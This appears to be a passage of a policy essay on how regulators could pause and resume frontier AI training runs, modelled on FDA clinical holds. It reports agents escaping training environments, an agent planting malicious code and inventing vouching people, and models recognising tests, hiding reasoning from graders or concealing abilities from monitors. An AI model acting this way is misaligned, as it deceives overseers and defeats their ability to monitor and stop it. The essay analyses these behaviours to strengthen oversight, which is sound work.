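Some evidence suggests that autonomous systems are hard to stop once they cause harm. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) used two language models to classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, with fixed rules for settling disagreements. In 35 incidents involving highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle but unavailable, and in 30 of these what was missing was the technology rather than the legal authority. But only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles or robots, so the finding is weak evidence about training runs.

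Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, can also put outsiders at risk. OpenAI's long-running model posted results on a public website while staff were using it. But a regulator could remove that risk by stopping the model's use while letting its training continue. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, lists these activities separately. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's "development, deployment, or internal use", according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

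Internal deployment would justify stopping training mainly when the two overlap, for example if a developer uses a model to write the tasks or score the answers in its own training. A ban on internal use would also be hard to enforce. *Certified Safe* warns that a company could secretly use a model that the regulator had not approved.

Theft could expose the public to a model that its developer never meant to release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, offers a precedent for treating unreleased models as a danger. In the text reproduced by CounselStack, "catastrophic risk" covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. In 2024, Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep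 out criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Stopping a training run limits how capable a stolen model would be, but the existing checkpoint remains as easy to steal as before. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to delay further training until security catches up, but not to stop a run without also securing the checkpoint.

### Pretraining without tools

Pretraining is the hardest case for a hold. In this first stage of training, which uses most of the computing power, a model learns from huge datasets. Without tools, the model cannot send a message or run a program, so nobody outside the company comes into contact with it.

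The case against holding pretraining is that the developer can still test the model before connecting it to anything. A hold on giving the model tools, using it internally or releasing it would prevent the same accidents with less disruption. It would also let the developer find out whether the suspected danger was real, which tests on smaller models may not show. The FDA lets companies make and study dangerous molecules for much the same reason.

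The argument for a hold starts from the difficulty of containing a model once it has been trained. Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then the model is a file that can be copied. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use AI chips, perhaps by detecting forbidden uses or verifying that chips run only approved models. It concludes that not training such a model would be far cheaper.

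That conclusion is persuasive if a regulator has good reason to expect a dangerous model, but regulators would usually be unsure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hold costs $500 million and containing a dangerous model would cost $50 billion. The hold pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of having to contain one by more than one percentage point. A hold that postpones the same run, with the same safeguards, might not lower that chance at all.

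On balance, pretraining without tools should not count as exposure by itself. A hold is reasonable when the developer's security is too weak for the model it expects to produce, or when it cannot test checkpoints well enough to notice danger before the run ends. A developer could fix either of these problems, but a hold based on a general fear of larger models would give it nothing specific to fix.

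### Translating the FDA's grounds

The FDA's main grounds for clinical holds have counterparts in AI training, but some are closer than others. The triggers in this table are hypothetical, though several resemble ones in published proposals.

| FDA ground | Counterpart in AI training | Observable trigger | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable and significant risk | Serious danger that safeguards do not control | Model crosses a capability threshold without the matching safeguard, or leaves its environment | Good, but risk is hard to measure |
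| Unqualified investigators | No competent team to contain and monitor the model | A serious alert goes unanswered, or nobody on duty can stop the run | Weak for credentials, better for supervision |
| Misleading or incomplete investigator brochure | False or incomplete information for the regulator, testers or staff | Unreported incident or omitted test result | Good |
| Insufficient information to assess risk | Developer cannot show what the model can do or whether it is contained | Missed checkpoint evaluation, or result far outside the forecast | Good, but open to overuse |
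| Design clearly deficient (Phases 2 and 3) | Safety tests that cannot answer the question they address | No test for a dangerous failure seen in an earlier model | Partial |

A capability threshold is a useful way to judge unreasonable risk because a regulator can check a test score more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster. OpenAI already uses such thresholds voluntarily. Perez notes that the company promises in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A regulator would need its own thresholds, since a company can rewrite its policy.

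A model's behaviour could also trigger a hold. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Secretary act against certain commercial systems after specified incidents. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing its abilities from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Officials could also act if unintended behaviour caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The behavioural triggers would suit a training hold better than these damage thresholds, because a hold is meant to prevent such harm.

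Insufficient information is the most valuable ground to copy, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power lacks it. To use that power, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines as a "present or impending" one. A skipped test alone would not obviously meet that definition. The bill would still give officials plenty of warning. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. It criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

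Nobody fully understands a frontier model, so a regulator could cite missing information to stop any run it disliked. The regulator could limit this power by agreeing with the developer, before the run, which tests each checkpoint needs and how unexpected a result would have to be to justify a hold. Whether a test had been missed would then not depend on the regulator's judgment. But if a model had concealed its abilities, even complete results might not be enough, because the regulator could no longer trust them.

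Misleading documents would be a good ground for a training hold, because a regulator would rely on the developer for most of its evidence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. These include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Perez observes that neither law lets anyone interrupt the model. A training hold could provide that power, but it should be triggered by a failure to report. If every promptly reported incident led to a hold, companies would have a reason to look less carefully for incidents.

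The ground for holding a trial because its investigators are unqualified is harder to apply to AI training, since the people who contain AI models have no qualification comparable to a doctor's licence and record of training. The regulator could instead check whether the company has someone on duty who understands the alerts and can stop the run. OpenAI's missed chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach was a failure of supervision, like those in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trials.

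Bad trial design, as a ground for a hold, has only a partial counterpart in AI training. A Phase 3 trial is meant to answer a question about a drug, but a company trains a model mainly to get a better model, so a regulator has little reason to judge whether the training method is good science. It does have reason to judge the safety tests. One of the FDA's examples of grounds for a hold is a protocol whose safety checks don't cover harmful effects already seen with the drug. Similarly, if an earlier model had broken out of its environment, a regulator could hold the next training run until the developer had a credible test for breakouts.

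### A ladder of partial holds

The FDA can stop one dose or one study and let others continue. The Kill Switch Act would also let officials limit access, cut computing power or disable a single ability before shutting a system down. The hypothetical steps below apply this graduated approach to training.

| Partial hold | What stops | What continues | When it would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No increase in computing power | Training beyond the approved total, or a larger run | Training up to that total, evaluation, safety research, internal use | Security or evaluation has fallen behind |
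| No tool-connected RL | RL in which the model can run code or reach other systems | Pretraining, RL without tools, safety research, supervised tests of containment | An agent has left its training environment |
| No internal deployment | Staff use of the model for ordinary work, including training other models | Isolated training, evaluation and safety research | The model has misused company systems or evaded monitoring |
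| No further training | Pretraining, RL and product fine-tuning of the model | Evaluation and small safety experiments on isolated copies | The developer cannot contain the model or has concealed a serious incident |

At every step the company should keep securing the saved model, preserving its records and investigating what went wrong. It could also keep selling older models unless they had the same fault. The regulator could start at any step and need not impose every restriction in order. If a model had misused an employee's password, for example, the regulator could stop internal use but let isolated RL continue. A complete stop on training should normally include a ban on ordinary internal use, because staff could otherwise keep using the latest checkpoint.

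A limit on computing power has to cover the whole training process. If only pretraining counted, the developer could make the model much more capable through RL while obeying the hold. Suppose the regulator has approved 2 × 10^26 operations and the developer has used 1.5 × 10^26 in pretraining. The remaining 0.5 × 10^26 must then cover both any further pretraining and any RL. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations similarly counts the original run and any later fine-tuning or RL.

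Even the strictest hold needs an explicit exception for evaluation. Some tests involve training a copy of the model a little further, and safety researchers may need to do the same to see whether a repair works. A ban on all training would stop this work. But the exception could become a loophole, because a company might describe ordinary improvements as safety research. To prevent this, the regulator could approve each experiment, cap its computing power and forbid the company from using the resulting copy for anything else.

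An abrupt shutdown could cause its own problems. Perez describes six places where someone can interrupt a running agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and none is sufficient alone. An agent's program may still carry out instructions the model issued before it stopped. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs investigators need, and it does not recall messages or payments the agent has already sent. If the model is connected to tools during the run, a sensible hold order would require the company to disconnect them, cancel pending actions, save the checkpoint and logs, and then stop the computation. In an emergency, disconnecting the tools would have to come before everything else.

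### When a hold should cover several developers

The best precedent for a hold across several companies is the FDA's 2003 hold on gene therapy trials that used the same kind of virus in the same kind of cell. In AI, the shared danger might be a flaw in isolation software that several companies use, or a widely used training method that turned out to teach models to hide their actions. One company's failure to report an incident would not justify stopping its competitors.

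Before extending a hold to other companies, a regulator should be able to explain how the danger could occur there and have some evidence that they use the same software or method. The hold should then stop only the affected activity. For example, if agents had escaped through a flaw in shared isolation software, the regulator could stop tool-connected reinforcement learning only at companies that used that software, and lift the hold on each company once it had repaired or replaced the software.

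Competition is a different reason for a joint hold. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause partly because rivals might continue, and a hold on every developer would reduce that pressure. But it would stop companies that had done nothing wrong and whose training might not pose the same danger. The FDA's rules offer no precedent for holding one company's trial merely because a competitor's is on hold.

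Some proposals would stop all large runs without evidence of a common fault. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This pause is closer to a moratorium than a clinical hold, because no developer could end it by correcting a deficiency. Unless the bill contains exceptions, its ban on modification could stop companies from repairing unsafe models.

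A national hold would leave foreign developers free to continue. *The Closing Window* therefore considers an agreement under which states would ban training above a set amount of computing power and monitor chips to verify that others complied. States would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, such as work on training across scattered computers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a global "pause button" that combines technical controls, tracking of computing resources and legal authority. Both approaches could support a hold across countries, but they would need inspection and enforcement that a domestic regulator could not set up alone.

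### Whether a government can stop a training run today

None of the AI-specific laws that Perez surveyed gives a government a clear power to stop a training run. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies he examined as of October 2026, only seven had binding requirements for any kind of stop. The European Commission comes closest for general-purpose models, but its power is over a model's presence on the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

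Officials in South Korea and Vietnam can require stops in some emergencies, and Chinese regulators can suspend AI services, but Perez classifies these as powers over systems or services already in operation. He does not claim to cover every jurisdiction, and a court order or general emergency law might apply to a training run somewhere. The US export-control order of June 2026 restricted access to two finished models. A similar order could disrupt training by barring foreign employees from working on a model, but it would not directly stop the run.

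California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run promptly and to state in advance when they would do so, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The Kill Switch Act would leave much of training uncovered even if Congress passed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, involved an unreleased model in that kind of test.

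The FRONTIER Act would come much closer to a training hold, because it covers development and internal use. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), companies that disobeyed an order could face civil or criminal penalties. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but blocking a release would not stop training.

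Neither House bill had become law by the end of November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Crowell & Moring cautions in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

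## What evidence would lift a hold on AI training

If a regulator names a specific deficiency when it imposes a hold, the developer knows what to fix, but the regulator still has to judge whether the fix worked. The format of the complete response that a drug sponsor submits to the FDA would carry over to AI training fairly easily. Providing the evidence would be harder, because a developer asking to resume training is asking to create a model that nobody has been able to test.

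### A complete response for a training run

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 during its 11-day pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI meant these guidelines mainly for internal use, but a regulator could adapt much of them. The hypothetical response below draws on them and on the drug cases. It assumes that an AI agent escaped from its training environment and reached the internet.

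| Part of the response | What the developer would submit | Grounds for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Account of the failure | A timeline, complete logs and a list of every outside system the agent reached | Missing logs, or affected outsiders who have heard nothing |
| Tested explanation | Experiments that make the behaviour appear and disappear | A story that fits the facts but that nobody has tested |
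| Correction | Changes to the environment, the training tasks or the model | A repair that blocks only the route the agent used |
| Independent check | Outsiders' attempts to defeat the repair | Outsiders saw only results the developer had selected |
| Residual risk | Known weaknesses, and a limit on how often the model might still misbehave | No limit, or no account of what the tests could miss |
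| Monitoring after restart | What the monitors watch, who answers alerts and what stops the run | Nobody on duty has the authority to stop it |

AI developers can test an explanation for a failure more easily than drug companies can. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI wants its researchers to look for root causes through ablation and resampling. In an ablation, they remove one suspected ingredient from training, such as a group of badly scored tasks, and see whether the behaviour goes away. In resampling, they rerun the model many times from the point just before it misbehaved. Juno, by contrast, could not treat the same patient twice to find out whether fludarabine had caused a death.

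Suppose a model breaks out in 60 of 200 replays, and a version trained without the suspect tasks breaks out in 6 of 200. The tasks were clearly a cause, but the second model still breaks out sometimes, so something else is wrong too. A developer that stopped investigating after finding the first cause would repeat Juno's mistake.

The developer may also have to correct models other than the one that misbehaved. Developers use models to write training data and to score other models' answers, so flawed behavior can spread from one model to another. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace all such uses of a misaligned model and remove their effects. A regulator should ask for a list of these uses, since otherwise the developer might retrain only the original model and not the models it influenced.

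The regulator would also have to define what counts as a failure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that OpenAI should count an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. That definition is better for deciding whether to lift a hold, because if only successful escapes counted, a developer could make the model itself look safer just by strengthening the safeguards around it.

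### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

OpenAI hopes its documents will eventually amount to safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as showing that a system is safe enough "to deploy in a given context". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development decisions, including training. Before a training run, though, the developer has no finished system to argue about.

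A developer can still argue that the conditions of a training run are safe without proving that the final model will behave well. It would have to show that the training environment could contain the most capable model the run might plausibly produce, that tests during training would reveal problems before the model outgrew its safeguards, that the run could be stopped in time, and that the checkpoints were protected from theft. OpenAI similarly relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain of a model's alignment at that stage.

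Belfield suggested in 2024 that a pre-training submission should cover the expected capabilities and risks, and the developer's information security and testing plans. He compared approval for a training run with the approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments.

Containment is the hardest of these claims to support. OpenAI's breakout tests use its strongest existing models to attack the environment, but the training run is meant to produce a stronger model. The developer could partly compensate by giving the attacking models advantages that the new model would not have, such as network diagrams and the source code of the isolation software. If the attacking models still failed to break out, the regulator would have some reason to think the environment had a margin of safety, though nobody could say exactly how large.

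The claim about stopping the run is easier to test. OpenAI's Control Room system stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Work also stops automatically if monitors find that a model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). But a fast switch is only useful once a person or a monitor notices the problem, which probably takes much longer than 35 seconds.

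A safety case for training should also expire when its assumptions fail. OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected training immediately if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. They also require a member of another team to write a dissent looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team to answer it.

A regulator would need to close two gaps in the guidelines. First, they cover RL but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes, and the Hugging Face breach began in a capability test. Second, they rely on listing risks and answering each one. thezvi worries about this approach, presumably because a list can omit risks nobody thought of, and doubts that even full compliance would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. That doubt is reasonable and a good reason to approve a small amount of training at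 a time.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, with the first focused on whether they can reliably monitor their models (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). It suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning is used in large part to produce those improvements, so perplexity alone would be a poor threshold for the kind of training that most needs one.

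### How many clean tests are enough?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published unusually detailed numbers on how often agents misbehave. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs (about 8 percent), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it.

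Suppose a regulator wanted evidence that a repaired model does this in fewer than 0.1 percent of runs. If the true rate were exactly 0.1 percent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 2,995 runs. A developer that completes that many independent runs without a failure can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

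| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

A test the size of AISI's would be far too small. Even if the model had passed all 122 runs, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2.4 percent. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass all 122 runs 89 percent of the time.

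Whether a 0.1 percent rate of unsanctioned actions is low enough depends on how often the model acts. If an RL run included a million attempts at tasks with internet tools, that rate would mean about 1,000 unsanctioned actions. The regulator should therefore set the limit according to the planned amount of training and the damage one failure could do.

### When 3,000 runs are worth far fewer

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, resemble real use and allow the regulator to infer how the model behaves when it matters. AISI's exercise illustrates how each assumption can fail.

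The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that one agent had left on a public website. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The 8 percent figure also combines models with very different rates. Nine of the ten bad runs came from the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 percent. One came from 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other five models had none in 44 runs. A regulator deciding whether to let Mythos 5 resume training would need that model's own rate, which the average badly understates.

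Repetition can cause the same problem without any contact between agents. If a developer runs 100 tasks 30 times each and every repetition of a task turns out the same way, the 3,000 runs provide only 100 independent results, and a clean record rules out only rates above about 3 percent. Since every run was clean, the results can't show how much the repetitions had in common. The developer should vary the tasks as widely as it can and count the tasks as well as the runs.

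AISI's tests also differed from ordinary use. The usual filters against hacking were off, and mistakes in some prompts made it appear that the task could be solved only by going beyond the intended scope. Agents sometimes misbehaved even when the instructions were correct. The 8 percent figure probably overstates how often these models would misbehave in public use, and AISI warns against applying it to other settings.

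A developer's tests are more likely to understate a model's failure rate than to overstate it. Suppose a model comes across a working password in one training task out of 500 and always misuses it. Its failure rate in training would be 0.2 percent, twice the regulator's limit. If the tests never included a password, the model would pass all of them, whether the developer ran 3,000 or 3 million.

### Models that recognise tests

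A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 of 3,000 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. A clean record would then rule out only rates of misbehaviour above 1 percent. If it recognised every test, the record would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

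The regulator would not know that the figure was 90 percent, because it is hard to measure whether a model recognizes an artificial task. A model may notice that a task looks artificial without writing so in its reasoning, so a count of such remarks gives only a minimum. AISI could read its agents' transcripts but still cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it calls its evidence mixed. Anthropic had the same unanswered question about its own models in August.

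Those cases also show that a model's belief that it is in a test can be dangerous in two ways. The model may behave well to pass, or it may attack a real company because it thinks the company is part of the exercise. Making tests easier to recognise to fix the second problem would make the first one worse.

OpenAI's guidelines say developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds above which the work cannot go ahead. A regulator could require the same, and ask the developer to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary training records. If misconduct is much more common in the training records, the regulator should give the test results little weight. The comparison is less useful for rare misconduct, which might not appear in either set.

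### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is much easier to catch. OpenAI found in its CoT-Control study that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which is encouraging because they will have difficulty hiding a plan there.

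OpenAI says monitoring a model's reasoning becomes harder as models become more capable, which is why it wants the first threshold to concern monitoring. Training can make this worse. If the program that scores a model's work penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out and do the same thing anyway. OpenAI therefore tells developers in its guidelines not to let automated graders see the reasoning. A complete response to a hold should state whether any grader saw the reasoning, even by accident, because the regulator would then have less reason to trust a record that looks clean.

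OpenAI monitors more than a model's written reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring: probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, models that review its reasoning and use of tools, and agents that investigate the whole transcript. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face breach, this system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The system was running during the September breach and raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

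The September alert is better evidence than the replay, but it is one success, and OpenAI's figures would not include escapes the monitors missed unless someone found them another way. Outsiders could measure the miss rate by planting violations in training records without telling the monitoring team. If they planted 299 and the monitors caught them all, that would support a miss rate below 1 percent for violations of that kind. It would be weak evidence of how well the monitors catch a model that is trying to avoid detection, so some of the planted violations should come from models instructed to hide what they are doing.

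### Restarting in stages

Since nobody can test the final model beforehand, a regulator could let the run resume in stages. The developer would restart from a checkpoint, add a fixed amount of training, then stop and test the result. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes OpenAI using smaller test runs in August. Such runs are safer than a staged restart, but they produce different models from the one that will continue training.

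The choice of checkpoint depends on what went wrong. If the fault was a gap in the network, the developer can use the latest checkpoint. If training taught the model to break rules, the developer should go back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour began, and test that checkpoint too.

Suppose the developer has 0.5 × 10^26 operations of approved training left. The regulator might release 0.05 × 10^26 for the first stage and allow larger stages if the results were good. The two sides would agree the tests in advance. *Certified Safe* proposes such an arrangement for releasing models, in which the regulator lists the requirements and the company plans experiments to meet each one. The results of a stage might lead to these decisions:

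| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Abilities within the forecast, failures within the agreed limit | Continue with a larger stage |
| Abilities above the forecast, failures within the limit | Revise the forecast and safeguards, then repeat a small stage |
| Too many failures | Stop and investigate |
| An escape, or signs that the model hid its abilities | Return to an earlier checkpoint and submit a new response |

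The agreed limit on the number of failures in a test should not be zero. A model with a true failure rate of 0.01 percent is ten times safer than a maximum rate of 0.1 percent requires, but it would still fail at least once in 2,995 runs about a quarter of the time. It would have only a 22 percent chance of completing five such tests without a failure. A developer facing those odds might be tempted to explain failures away or choose easier tasks.

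A larger test solves much of this problem. About 6,300 test runs with no more than two failures support the same 0.1 percent limit, and the safer model would pass 97 percent of the time. The developer would still have to investigate any failure, and a serious enough one should stop the training run regardless of the total. The developer also couldn't combine results from different training stages to reach 6,300, because each stage changes the model.

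This much testing might be slow and expensive. The misconduct in AISI's exercise took place over four days, and a developer would have to run thousands of long tasks at once to finish in a reasonable time. A regulator could save the full test for the first stage, large jumps in ability and the end of the training run, and use smaller tests in between, although a smaller test can miss a rare failure.

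### Who decides, and how quickly

A named official at the regulator should make the decision to restart, as a division director does at the FDA. OpenAI's guidelines give a veto to each of several senior people, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety. That is a sensible internal check, and thezvi would extend it to the board and technical staff. But these executives all work for the company that wants the run to continue.

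The law would also have to assign the burden of proof. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's development or deployment of AI. When a hold is based on missing evidence, the developer should carry the burden, as a drug sponsor does.

These deadlines are one possibility, adapted from the FDA's:

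| Step | Time limit for the regulator | If the regulator is late |
|---|---|---|
| List the deficiencies | 5 days after the order | The head of the agency must supply the list or lift the hold |
| Check that a response is complete | 5 days | The response counts as complete |
| Decide on a complete response | 30 days, or 10 for a narrow repair | The hold continues, and the head of the agency has 7 days to decide |
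| Decide after each stage of a restart | 5 days | Training stays paused, with the same 7-day limit |
| Decide an appeal | 21 days | The developer can go to court |

Thirty days is longer than OpenAI's 11-day pause but shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to delay pretraining new frontier models, according to InfoCom. The shorter limit for narrow repairs would matter most to developers. A company that has closed one network gap shouldn't have to wait as long as one that has retrained its model.

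If the regulator misses its deadline for deciding whether to lift a hold, training should stay paused, as a held drug trial does. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts works the same way. But a regulator could then keep a company on hold by doing nothing. Sending late cases to the head of the agency and publishing the number of them would make that harder.

An appeal should go first to technical experts who had no part in the original decision, since most disputes would be about evidence. A court could then check whether the regulator had followed the law. Courts are less suited to deciding when a training run is safe. In September, according to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. A judge who granted that request would still need someone to specify what the third party should check.

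### Who could check the evidence

A regulator that relied on the developer's own tests would have the problem the FDA had in Pennsylvania. The closest thing to an independent check is Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a promise OpenAI said it would match.

Anthropic has begun to keep its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that six researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR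 can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. There is much less public evidence of progress at OpenAI. According to a headline on 23 September, OpenAI would let outside organisations assess safety during training and development, but it has not described any arrangement as detailed as Anthropic's with METR.

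METR's earlier work suggests what these evaluators could do. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk through automated AI research, and an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. That exchange is quite close to a deficiency letter and a response, except that METR could not stop anything while it waited.

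METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under a system of holds, crossing a threshold could stop training, so the developer should not be the only one to judge whether a model has crossed it.

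The main weakness is that other people can't always check METR's work. It reported on 5 November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the redacted evidence would help other developers go faster. He also said this assessment was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. The list of permitted redactions under that arrangement is meant to be narrow, but one item, "details of a model's architecture", could still cover a good deal.

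McCandlish's reason justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator. An official deciding whether to lift a hold should see everything METR saw, under a duty of confidentiality like the one that covers drug companies' trade secrets. The evaluators should also be able to report to the regulator without asking the company first, and someone other than the company should choose and pay them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. It could help evaluators agree on tests, but it would be poorly placed to judge the companies that founded it.

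A government could do some of the testing itself. AISI has the staff and access to test unreleased models with their filters off, and it stopped its July exercise within an hour of the first alert. But that alert came from its general security system, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents. It has since begun to add this monitoring and intends to have METR review what happened. Anyone who tests a model under a hold will need containment at least as good as the developer's, or the test could cause the accident that the hold was meant to prevent.

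## Where the comparison with drug trials fails

The FDA's clinical holds depend on features of the drug industry that a law on AI could not simply copy. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out the conditions that have made approval regulation workable for medicines. The regulator can identify the product and the firms that develop it, measure the risks, see which tests take place, detect undeclared development and enforce its rules. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think better tests and experience with lighter rules could change that.

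They were considering a regime in which firms need permission to proceed. Such a regime demands more of a regulator than a hold does. The FDA can stop a trial because it knows too little, so an AI regulator could impose a hold even if it could not certify a model as safe. The gaps matter more when the regulator has to enforce the hold, decide when to lift it and justify the delay.

### A model keeps changing

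A drug candidate is usually a particular molecule. Since every participant takes the same substance, the FDA can combine results from thousands of people. Training changes an AI model continually, and after release customers can fine-tune it on new examples or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell point out that any of these changes can alter the risks, so it is hard to say when a modified model becomes a new one, or whether test results for the old version still apply.

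Medicine has dealt with a milder version of this problem. Juno made JCAR015 separately from each patient's own cells, so no two batches were identical, but the FDA could treat them as one product because they came from the same process. An AI law could define a product by its origin, so that a hold covered the named model, every saved checkpoint and any model trained from them. The developer could register a digital fingerprint for each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would show that a file had changed, but not whether the change was dangerous, so the rules would also have to state how much further training, or which new tools, would require fresh tests.

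A drug that a company has abandoned poses little danger, because somebody would have to obtain it, manufacture more and persuade people to take it. But a thief who copies the weights of a paused AI model can use them at once on rented chips. OpenAI locked away its research model after the Hugging Face breach, and an order to stop training should likewise state who may open the saved model and where every copy is. Deleting the model would remove the risk of theft but also destroy evidence about what went wrong. An encrypted copy that no single employee can unlock is a reasonable compromise, and it needs no new technology.

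### Finding the developers
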